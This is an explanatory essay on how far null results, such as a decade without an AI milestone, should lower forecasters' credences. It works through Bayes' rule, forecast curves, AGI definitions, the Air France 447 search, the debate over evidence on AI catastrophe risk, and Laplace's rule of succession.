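# How much should a decade of null results change an AI forecast?

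## How Bayes' rule measures a failure to find something

A null result is a search that fails to find its target, or a stated period that passes without the event people were watching for. An expedition has a null result if it digs where it planned to and doesn't find the fossil. So does a forecaster who gave some chance to an AI milestone within ten years, if the milestone hasn't happened by then. Both then have to decide how far to lower their confidence. Usually they should lower it somewhat without dropping the idea altogether.

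Artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Over the following decades, some of the field's founders predicted machines with human-level ability by dates that passed without them. AI progress was fast in 2025 and 2026, so a null decade from 2027 to 2036 is hypothetical, but forecasters can prepare for it. The arithmetic is the same as for a past decade. Most of it comes from a theorem by the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, which a friend published in 1763, after Bayes's death.

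### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Bayes' rule is easiest to use when credences are turned into odds: a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

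Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between two views of some milestone. It has a 30% chance of arriving in the coming decade on the fast view and no chance on the slow view. The decade passes without it. The probability of that outcome was 70% on the fast view and 100% on the slow view, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7. Odds of 1 to 1 become 0.7 to 1, and the forecaster's credence in the fast view falls from 50% to 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41%.

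If the fast view instead gives the milestone a 90% chance within the decade, the same ten uneventful years have only a 10% chance on that view. The odds become 0.1 to 1, and the credence falls to about 9%. The fall is larger than in the previous case because the fast view gave success a higher probability.

| Chance of success in the decade, on the fast view | Credence after a null decade, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
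|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 79.8% |
| 10% | 47% | 78% |
| 30% | 41% | 74% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |

The size of the update also depends on how likely success was under the rival view. If the chance of success had been 20% under the slow view and 30% under the fast view, the likelihood ratio would be 0.7 / 0.8, and a 50% credence in the fast view would fall only to about 47%. If the chance had been the same under both views, a decade of null results would not favor either one.

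### The slogan about absence of evidence

A common reply to this reasoning is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the phrase to a quarrel among British geologists in the 1890s. Henry Howorth doubted that a glacier had carried some foreign boulders to England, and suggested that Danish pirates had brought them as anchors. He asked where the ridge of debris was that a glacier should have left at its front. Thomas Sheppard answered in 1895 that such a ridge might already have been found, and that the ice sheet could have existed even without one. Sheppard credited the phrase to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell.

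Bell himself did not stick to it. Two years later he argued against the theory that the sea had once covered the land and floated the boulders in on ice. He thought a sea at that height would have left marks in innumerable places across the country, and there were almost none. Bell was right to treat the two cases differently, because a single ridge can vanish or escape notice far more easily than all the marks of a sea over a whole country.

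The philosopher Elliott Sober gave this distinction a careful probabilistic treatment in a paper of 2009. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a commentary on Sober's paper, puts the core of the argument in one line. Write *e* for finding the thing and *h* for the hypothesis:

P(e | h) > P(e | not-h) exactly when P(no e | h) < P(no e | not-h)

Under either hypothesis, the chance of a find and the chance of no find add up to one, so whichever hypothesis makes a find more likely must make a failure less likely. An experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could therefore also disconfirm it, which Strevens calls the "risk principle."

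Read literally, the slogan is false whenever somebody has really looked and a find would have counted in the hypothesis's favor. It is true when nobody has looked, as with the expedition that Strevens sets aside because its truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields and it has no result. It is nearly true when a find was improbable all along, as in the first row of the table, where a credence of 50% drops by a quarter of a percentage point. Brewer reports Sober's explanation that the slogan survives because people see little harm in calling a very small difference no difference.

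Small differences can add up, however. Suppose the fast view gives the milestone a 10% chance each year and the slow view gives it none. One uneventful year lowers a forecaster's confidence in the fast view from 50% to 47%, and ten lower it to 26%. A forecaster who ignores each year's update because it is small will still be at 50% at the end of the decade, almost double the correct figure.

Strevens raises a different objection, which is more troublesome for forecasters. Everyone can agree that a failed search counts against the hypothesis, but people can reasonably disagree about how much, because that depends on the detection probability (the chance that the search would have found the thing if it existed). For a fossil, this depends on how the animal lived and died, whether its remains fossilized, and whether they ended up where the expedition dug. If the creature never existed, the chance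 of finding its fossil is zero, so a find proves that it existed, however likely people thought a find was. Strevens concludes that a find is objective evidence, while a failure to find is typically only subjective evidence, which science has reason to discount.

His conclusion is too strong for a forecaster, who must hold some credence in 2037 whether or not the evidence meets a scientific standard. But the asymmetry he describes is real. Suppose one person thinks the milestone, if possible, has a 30% chance of arriving within the decade, and another thinks 90%. If it arrives, both will agree that it was possible. If it doesn't, they can agree on every fact about the decade and still end up 41% and 9% confident that it is possible. Learning from a null result therefore depends mostly on defending the estimated chance of arrival, preferably in a pre-set update, a statement written before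 the evidence arrives that gives the credence that will follow from each possible outcome.

Brewer thinks the probabilistic account is incomplete. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when the Earth's crust began to move in plates. Many of them think certain rocks form only where plates collide or slide under one another, and those rocks are almost entirely missing from the older record. Very old rocks of any kind are scarce, so nobody should strongly expect to find these. Some geologists, including Robert Stern, still treat their absence as a sign that plate movement started late. Brewer defends the practice, arguing that it gives researchers a reason to investigate how such rocks form and what destroys them.

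That is a good reason to investigate, but not to lower a credence further than the likelihood ratio allows. Stern argues that erosion affects the different rocks differently, so heavy erosion would have scrambled the pattern in which they appear together over time, and that pattern is still there. If he is right, the missing rocks would have survived if they had ever formed. The detection probability was then higher than his critics suppose, and Bayes' rule already gives him his larger update.

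### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the decade begins, the forecaster can work out what credence each outcome would lead to. Those future credences have to average out to the present one:

P(h) = P(h | success) × P(success) + P(h | no success) × P(no success)

Today's credence equals the average of tomorrow's possible credences, each weighted by its probability. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence, and LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives its older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

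In the first example, the forecaster's possible credences after the decade, weighted by their probabilities, average to the 50% the forecaster started with. Success has a 30% chance under the fast view and no chance under the slow view, so its overall chance is 15%. A success would raise the credence in the fast view to 100%, and a null decade, which has a probability of 85%, would lower it to 41.2%. The average is 0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 41.2%, which is 50%. In the 90% version, the overall chance of success is 45%, and the average is 0.45 × 100% + 0.55 × 9.1%, which is again 50%.

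If a success would raise a forecaster's credence in a hypothesis, a failure must lower it, though perhaps only slightly if success was unlikely. Someone who would have treated a breakthrough in 2030 as evidence for the fast view, but who says in 2037 that its absence is no evidence against that view, has misapplied Bayes' rule in one of the two cases.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster lowered his probability that AI would soon fully automate AI research. He had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, and the year's releases did not show it. He also saw a case for raising the probability, since the year had made a steady and fairly quick trend look more reliable, but he judged that case weaker. Progress did speed up in 2026, but that does not make the earlier update a mistake, because he had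 given a fast 2025 a real chance and it had not happened.

The principle is easy to misapply when there are more than two possibilities, because a null result can make one version of a hypothesis more likely while making the hypothesis as a whole less likely. In 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, because it suggested a coordinated attack to come. As an argument that saboteurs existed, this was wrong, because sabotage would certainly have counted as evidence for them, so its absence had to count against them. The narrower claim that the lack of sabotage made an organized network more likely can be coherent. Suppose an official assigns a probability of one-third each to an organized network that would wait for a single large strike, scattered saboteurs who would have acted by now, and no saboteurs.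 A quiet few months rules out the scattered saboteurs. The probability of an organized network then rises from one-third to one-half, while the probability that there are any saboteurs falls from two-thirds to one-half.

### Forecast curves and the conditioning formula

AI forecasters usually consider a range of possible dates rather than two rival views. A forecast curve, F, describes this range by giving the probability that the event will have happened by each future date. For example, F(2036) = 20% means a 20% chance that it happens by the end of 2036. The curve can never go down, and it need not reach 100%, since the event may never happen. The median date is when the curve reaches 50%.

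The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. A curve can be converted into hazard rates and back. With a steady hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance of the event within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Suppose now that date T arrives without the event. What is the chance that it happens by some later date t? Before T, the probability of the event falling between the two dates was F(t) − F(T). The probability of getting to T without it was 1 − F(T). Dividing the first by the second gives the conditioning formula:

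chance by t, after a null result up to T = (F(t) − F(T)) / (1 − F(T))

A forecaster might give the milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and a 50% chance by the end of 2056. If 2036 passes without it, the chance by 2056 falls to (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 37.5%. The new median is the date by which the original forecast gave a 60% chance, because the 40 percentage points between 20% and 60% are half of the remaining 80.

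In this example, the forecast falls from 50% to 37.5% because ten of the thirty years have passed without the milestone. The forecaster in 2037 still thinks it about as likely in any given year as before. The original curve implies an average hazard rate of about 2.2% a year up to 2036 and about 2.3% a year from then to 2056. If the rate stayed at 2.3% beyond 2056, the chance of reaching the milestone in the thirty years after 2036 would again be about one half.

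The formula is Bayes' rule applied to dates. The null result rules out every date up to T. It was certain to occur if the true date is later, so the probabilities of later dates all rise by the same factor to make up for what was removed. The formula also accounts for any rival views averaged into the curve. Suppose the 20% and the 50% came from averaging a fast view (30% by 2036, 80% by 2056) with a slow one (10% and 20%), each at a credence of one half. The null decade lowers the fast view's share to 44% and raises the slow view's to 56%. The chance by 2056 is now 71% on the fast view and 11% on the slow view. Averaging those with the new shares gives 37.5%, the same as applying the formula to the whole curve. A forecaster who has already done that should therefore not lower the result a second time for having been too optimistic.

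Subtracting the new chance from the old one gives a handy expression for the size of the fall:

fall = (F(T) / (1 − F(T))) × (1 − F(t))

The first factor is the odds the forecaster gave to an early arrival, and the second is the chance they had already given to no arrival by t.

Two forecasts from 2026 show how much the answer can vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts about systems that outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such systems exist. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80%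 gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

If more than a decade passed without the milestone, through the end of 2039, this forecaster's probability of it arriving before 2100 would fall only slightly, from 80% to 75%. The probability of it arriving before 2050 would fall more, from 40% to 25%, and the median date would move from about 2057 to 2065.

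The other forecast is much steeper. It comes from the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The update estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the forecasters, Brendan, gives a 60% chance of this by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If it had not happened by January 2030, the chance by January 2035 would fall from 80% to 50%, a drop of thirty points in less than four years. The two forecasts concern different milestones, so comparing them cannot show which is better, but a short null period would lower the steeper one far more.

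Brendan's figures also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government ordered a halt in 2028 and the forecast AI had not appeared by 2030, that would not be the null result his curve describes, so the fall to 50% would not follow.

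## Defining the null result

A decade without a milestone can mean that thousands of people tried and failed, that hardly anyone tried, that someone succeeded and nobody recognized it, or that no serious theory expected success so soon. These cases call for very different updates, and a forecaster who chooses among them afterwards will be tempted to pick the most comfortable one. Forecasters should therefore first answer four questions in writing, preferably before the decade begins: what exactly counts as the milestone, how much effort goes into reaching it, whether anyone would notice a success, and whether any hypothesis predicts one by the end of the decade.

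### What exactly did not happen?

In September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The field has no test that everyone accepts, so someone who had forecast AGI by the end of 2026 could record either a success or a null result.

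Davidson's forecasting report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, uses one of the strictest definitions of AGI. It covers only programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the abilities of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten parts worth 10% each. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and found both especially weak at storing long-term memories. A model with no long-term memory could score at most 90% on this scale.

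OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed. The definition leaves room for this disagreement because it doesn't explain how to measure "highly autonomous" or "most."

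Other definitions are easier to meet. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarizes a *Nature* essay in which Eddy Chen and three colleagues define general intelligence as breadth and depth without perfection and conclude that machines have it. The advisory firm Forrester published a definition thirteen months before it assessed Astra, and declared that definition met in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

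| Definition | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, first of four stages | Effective work in a specific domain, under close supervision | Met in September 2026 |
| The *Nature* essay | Breadth and depth, without perfection | Met by February 2026 |
| OpenAI | High autonomy, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Disputed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The abilities of a well-educated adult, in ten equal parts | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
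| Davidson | Virtually any cognitive task, as well as any human, at no more than human cost | Not met |

A precise definition can still test for the wrong thing. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, which was still open in mid-2026 with a median forecast of September 2027. One of its conditions is a good score on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by a system trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than ten SAT exams. The condition presumably exists to rule out memorized answers, but it now mostly tests what developers put in the training data.

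The definition should also specify which systems count. Around the time of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. A forecaster has to decide beforehand whether unreleased models count, and whether several systems may share the work, as in Davidson's definition, which allows a collection of narrower programs.

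Changing the definition after each success does more damage, because it turns successes into null results. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recalls that when programs mastered chess and Go, and again when chatbots appeared, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart. Suppose the chance of a chess champion program within a decade was 90% under a fast view of AI and 20% under a slow view, and the program arrived on time. A forecaster who started at 50% should now be 82% confident in the fast view. A forecaster who instead decides that chess never required real intelligence, and records the decade as a failure, falls to 11%.

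If people always raise the bar after a success, they will say "not yet" whether progress is fast or slow. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a long list of such verdicts is no evidence about the speed of progress.

There can be good reasons to change a definition. Chess, for example, turned out to need less general ability than many people had expected. But the forecaster should still record chess as a success, with its date, and open a separate question with its own forecast curve for the harder milestone. A definition can also become easier to meet. *AGI is Here* (2026) judges the models of early 2026 by what its author would probably have called AGI in 2018. An honest person can misremember that, which is another reason to write the definition down in advance.

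### How much trying did the period hold?

Exposure is the amount of effort put into a problem over a period. Forecasters can measure it in years, researcher-years or computing power, and the choice matters because effort rarely stays constant. A decade of null results is much weaker evidence if only a handful of people worked on the problem than if every large technology company did. Counting years also overstates exposure during a deliberate pause, when little work is done.

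Davidson counts computing power in steps of 1%. Each time the largest training run to date grows by 1%, AI developers have had one more try. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much computing power AGI needs, and the answer could be off by a factor of a million. Going from one unit to two then counts as much as going from a million units to two million. The number of tries in a year is

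number of 1% increases = ln(growth factor) / ln(1.01)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If training compute grows fourfold in a year, the year holds about 139 increases of 1%. At 2.5-fold growth it holds about 92, and if the largest run doesn't grow at all it holds none.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of measurements updated in November 2026, gives several growth rates that a forecaster could use. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, so the largest training run would grow at that rate if spending on it stayed flat.

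The table shows what each rate would mean if it lasted ten years, assuming that each 1% increase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the milestone on the fast view and no chance on the slow view.

| Yearly growth of the largest training run | 1% increases in a year | In ten years | Chance of a null decade on the fast view | Credence in the fast view afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
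| 5-fold | 162 | 1,617 | 20% | 17% |
| 2.5-fold | 92 | 921 | 40% | 28% |
| 1.49-fold | 40 | 401 | 67% | 40% |

All three decades end without the milestone, but the forecaster's credence falls by 33 points in the first and by 10 in the last.

The fivefold rate probably won't hold for a whole decade. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year while chip sales grew 2.5-fold, the ratio of its size to those sales would double every year, growing about a thousandfold in ten years. Companies can use chips for longer and give more of them to a single run, but probably not on that scale. For 2027 to 2036, the 2.5-fold row looks like a better starting point until the decade ends and the real figure can replace it.

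Past decades should also be measured by how much computing grew. Davidson starts from the computing power that a dollar bought in 1956 and ends with GPT-3, a 2020 model that cost about $4.6 million to train. The price of computing fell by a factor of a hundred billion over that period, so the total growth equals roughly 4,100 increases of 1% in 64 years, or 64 a year. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year, ten years would contain as many 1% increases as fourteen average years of that period.

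Measuring progress by computing power also leaves a lot out. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Better algorithms accounted for much of the progress. Davidson cites an older example from image recognition, where better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same performance 44-fold in seven years, equivalent to about 380 successive 1% gains in efficiency. A count of raw computing power would miss all of them.

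In the two decades to 2019, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year. If total researcher-years grew at the same rate, they increased by 1% ten or eleven times a year. But a count of human researchers would leave out the research that AI systems now do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

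No single unit for counting attempts is right, and Davidson's own forecasts change severalfold with the choice. It is sensible to choose two units before the decade begins and calculate the update in both. If the two updates differ widely, the gap shows how much the conclusion depends on what counts as an attempt.

### Would anyone have noticed a success?

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people aboard. Searchers needed almost two years to find the wreck. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they used the earlier failed searches to work out where it was.

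The plane's last messages indicated that the wreck was within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. Aircraft and ships searched for almost six days before finding any floating debris. Each of the two flight recorders had an acoustic beacon with a battery life of about 40 days. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days, mostly along the intended flight path, and heard nothing. In August 2009 a ship scanned a patch of sea floor farther south with sonar and also found nothing.

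A group of oceanographers then used estimates of the currents to trace the floating bodies and debris back to where the plane might have hit the water. They drew a rectangle north and west of the last known position that, by their calculation, had a 95% chance of containing the wreck. In April and May 2010 teams searched the rectangle with sonar, and then an area to its south and west, without success.

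In July 2010 the French accident investigators asked Stone and colleagues for a map of where the wreck was most likely to be. They started by combining three sources of information. They gave 35% of the weight to a map that treated every point within the 40 miles alike, 35% to one based on nine earlier crashes in which pilots had lost control at cruising altitude, and 30% to one based on the drift of the bodies. Then they took each failed search in turn and reduced the probability of every spot according to the chance that the search would have found the wreck there:

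new weight of a spot = old weight × (1 − detection probability at that spot)

Afterwards they rescaled the weights to add up to one. They assumed the sonar searches had a 90% chance of detecting the wreckage, so a spot that sonar had covered kept a tenth of its weight before rescaling. They trusted the search for floating debris much less. It had found nothing for six days, which seemed so unlikely that they assigned a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

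If a ship passed within 1,730 meters of a working beacon, its sensors had at least a 90% chance of detecting it. The analysts used 90% because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic about their equipment. Records of earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92%. If they sat so close together that both would survive or both would fail, it was 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The analysts averaged the two cases, counting the independent one for a quarter and the other for three quarters. This gave a 77% chance of detection, so each spot the ships had covered kept 23% of its weight.

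The wreck was in the area the ships had covered. Because the analysts had doubts about the beacons, they had drawn a second map, which assumed that both had failed. On that map the silence did not change the probabilities, and the wreck's true location had a high probability. The 2011 search began near the last known position and found the wreck within a week, about 14,000 feet down. Investigators later connected one of the recovered beacons to a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal. Welsh (2014) notes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found the plane if they had assumed the area was empty because it had already been searched.

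A simplified example shows the effect of each assumption. Suppose the area the ships covered had a 60% chance of containing the wreck before they began listening. With a detection probability of 77%, the silence lowers that chance to 26%. If both beacons had certainly failed, it would stay at 60%. Now suppose a sonar search covers three quarters of the remaining area and finds nothing. The chance that the wreck is in the area the ships covered rises from 26% to 51%. Someone who had put that chance at zero after the silence would still have it at zero, whatever the later searches found.

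The analysts' figures also show why repeating a search may add little. Before anyone listened, the chance that both beacons had failed was about 16%. If the wreck was in the covered area, the chance of hearing nothing was 23%, including the 16% chance that both beacons were dead. If the ships had covered the area three times and the analysts had treated the passes as independent, they would have multiplied the area's weight by 0.23 three times, leaving about 1% of it. The correct figure would have been about 16%, because no number of passes can detect a dead beacon. Stone and colleagues write that a better method would have been to work out the chances of beacon failure and of each location together, instead of drawing two separate maps.

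Ten years of results from one flawed AI test all share that test's flaw. ARC-AGI-3, for example, requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If a forecaster had defined the milestone as 95% on the standard setup, the result would have been null, even though the same model could pass with the other setup.

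Other measures miss whole kinds of progress. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It doesn't depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so anyone watching only the loss could miss a large gain from that stage. More broadly, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is getting harder to measure what the public models of late 2026 can do as they improve.

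If a success could go unnoticed, the chance of a null result on any view is 1 minus the product of the chance of success and the probability of detecting it. In the earlier example, the fast view gave the milestone a 30% chance, and a null decade lowered the probability of that view from 50% to 41%. If the forecaster would have noticed a success only 80% of the time, it falls to 43% instead, a negligible difference. But if the fast view gave the milestone a 90% chance, its probability falls to 22% with imperfect detection, compared with 9% with perfect detection. The more confidently a view predicted success, the more its supporters can gain by blaming the test, so forecasters should write down the detection probability before the results come in.

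For most large AI milestones, the chance of detection over a full decade should be fairly high. A company might keep secret for some months an AI that could do nearly all office work, but it would have strong reasons to sell the system, and the effects on employment and prices would be hard to miss. Detection is harder for milestones that depend on one test score, and for anything that happens inside a laboratory near the end of the decade.

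### Did any hypothesis predict success by then?

A thorough search that finds nothing is evidence against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicted that the search would find something. This condition is the main issue in a dispute from 2025 and 2026 over whether the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is evidence against the risk of one.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion." El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years later, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement of this kind, or an AI with dangerously wrong goals that nobody can fix. He argues that this record "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about a near-term catastrophe. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* reports a similar change of mood, and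 suggests that a year of new models without ill effects may have helped cause it.

The usual reply is that the danger begins only above some level of ability that AI has not reached. One of El Louadi's targets, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a conditional claim as its title. If nobody has built a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to be alive, and so do their critics, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Even if a version of the view gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2026, the absence of one would have a likelihood ratio of 0.98, enough to move a credence of 50% to 49.5%.

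El Louadi's own description of the claims supports this reply. He says his opponents predict disaster within the next decade, and he was writing in November 2025, when almost none of that decade had passed. His sixty years were also a weaker test of Good's idea than they seem. If the total computing power used for training grows fivefold a year, the latest year accounts for about four fifths of everything ever used, so by that measure most of the sixty years barely tested the idea.

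He answers the point about a threshold by saying that performance has improved smoothly as developers have added computing power, without the sudden jump an intelligence explosion should produce. A jump would be evidence of an explosion, and its absence would be evidence against one if somebody had looked where a jump could appear. But he calculated the curve in his chart from the growth in computing power and a formula that predicts loss from computing power, rather than from measured performance. Because both the growth and the formula are smooth, the curve would be smooth whether or not an explosion was under way, so the chart's detection probability is close to zero.

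He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. By then the best models were scoring near the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

The skeptics are still right about some versions of the risk argument. Suppose a theory implied a 60% chance that models as capable as those of 2026 would already have caused a serious disaster. If none has happened, a 50% credence in that theory should fall to 29%. Now suppose an observer gives one-third each to this early-warning theory, to a theory in which the danger appears only above a threshold, and to there being no serious danger. After a period without disaster, credence in the threshold theory rises from 33% to 42%, but total credence in danger falls from 67% to 58%.

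People who would have counted a serious accident in 2026 as support for their worries have to count a year without one as some evidence against those worries, by the conservation of expected evidence. If people expect no visible signs before a catastrophe, a quiet year isn't evidence against their view, but they can't count smaller accidents as support for it either.

The evidence on self-improvement has also changed since El Louadi wrote. He stressed that human researchers made every major architectural advance of 2023 to 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic's models were leading about a quarter of the company's research and development, under human supervision. That is well short of Good's runaway loop, but it is a step toward it, so an update based on seeing no such steps needs to be revised.

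Another difficulty is that nobody survives to record a catastrophe that kills everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with the impact that is thought to have ended the age of the dinosaurs. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the kind of mass extinction that eventually allowed humans to evolve. People can only look back on a history of the Earth that produced them, so they will tend to underestimate how dangerous it was.

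This bias can be large. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening in a given period and leaves observers alive in one case out of ten. Out of 1,000 planets facing this risk, 800 would have no catastrophe, 180 would have one that kills everyone, and 20 would have one that somebody survives. Of the 820 planets that still have observers, only 20, or 2.4%, would have a catastrophe in their past. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, observers would find none in their records, however high the risk had been.

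It is less clear what an individual survivor should conclude. Under the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, survival lowers credence in a theory that made it unlikely. Under the selection argument, it doesn't, because nobody could have observed the other outcome. The disagreement matters little for the years up to 2026, since few theories assigned much probability to extinction by then, but by 2037 it could matter a great deal. If AI companies had built superintelligence early in the decade, credence in a theory that gave a 70% chance of extinction by 2036 would fall from 50% to 23% under the ordinary rule and stay at 50% under the selection argument.

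The selection effect does not apply to predictions of smaller disasters. If an AI system caused an accident that killed thousands of people, billions would survive to observe it, so a decade without such an accident is ordinary evidence against any theory that predicted one.

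## Sizing the update when the yearly chance is fixed but unknown

A forecaster who gives a milestone a 30% chance in the coming decade has no past successes on which to base that figure. One approach is to assume that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and to use the years of failure to narrow it down. The size of the update then follows from the model, and the forecaster has to defend only a few starting assumptions.

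### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Three sunrises don't justify certainty, even though the sun has risen on 100% of the days observed. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed chance of rising each day and that, before the first day, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

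The same reasoning works for an event that keeps failing to happen. Let p be its chance of happening in one trial, such as a year. Ten failures in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if p is 50%, and about 90% if p is 1%, so they count heavily against the high value and hardly at all against the low one. After n failures, each possible value of p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging p with those weights gives the rule of succession:

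chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (n + 2)

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record, then taking the share of successes, gives the same answer.

For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failing on each trial and updates after each one. The product is (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) and so on. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

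chance of success within the next k trials = k / (n + k + 1)

Davidson applied this to AGI, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then was 16/81, or about 20%.

The same formula gives implausibly high chances when applied in 1956: 50% for AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. A forecaster who starts with too high an estimate and then updates correctly on 64 years without AGI will still have too high an estimate in 2020.

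The answer for the early years also depends on how long a trial lasts, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whether it lasts a month or thirty years. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

### Removing the length of a trial

Laplace's rule gives different forecasts depending on how the past is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%.

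Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit. After T years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

This follows from the formula for k trials. If each year contains m trials, the chance is mt / (mT + mt + 1). As m grows, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible, so the result no longer depends on the unit of time.

The chance for the next decade is then 50% after 10 null years, 12.5% after 70 and 11.1% after 80. The year 2026 is 70 years after Dartmouth, so the rule gives 12.5% today. A null decade from 2027 to 2036 would lower the chance for the following ten years to 11.1%, a drop of only 1.4 percentage points.

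The repair does not fix the early optimism. After one null year, the chance for the next decade is 10/11, which is 91% again. Davidson illustrates this mistake with a person who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for about another month. Most buildings last much longer, and a person who knows this should not start from a rule that leaves it out.

Sevilla and Erdil first tried a starting assumption that doesn't depend on the unit of time, but with no successes on record it implied, absurdly, that the event would never happen. They avoided this by adding one virtual success, an imaginary success counted before any real evidence. This makes very low rates less likely from the outset, so they warn against using the rule when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

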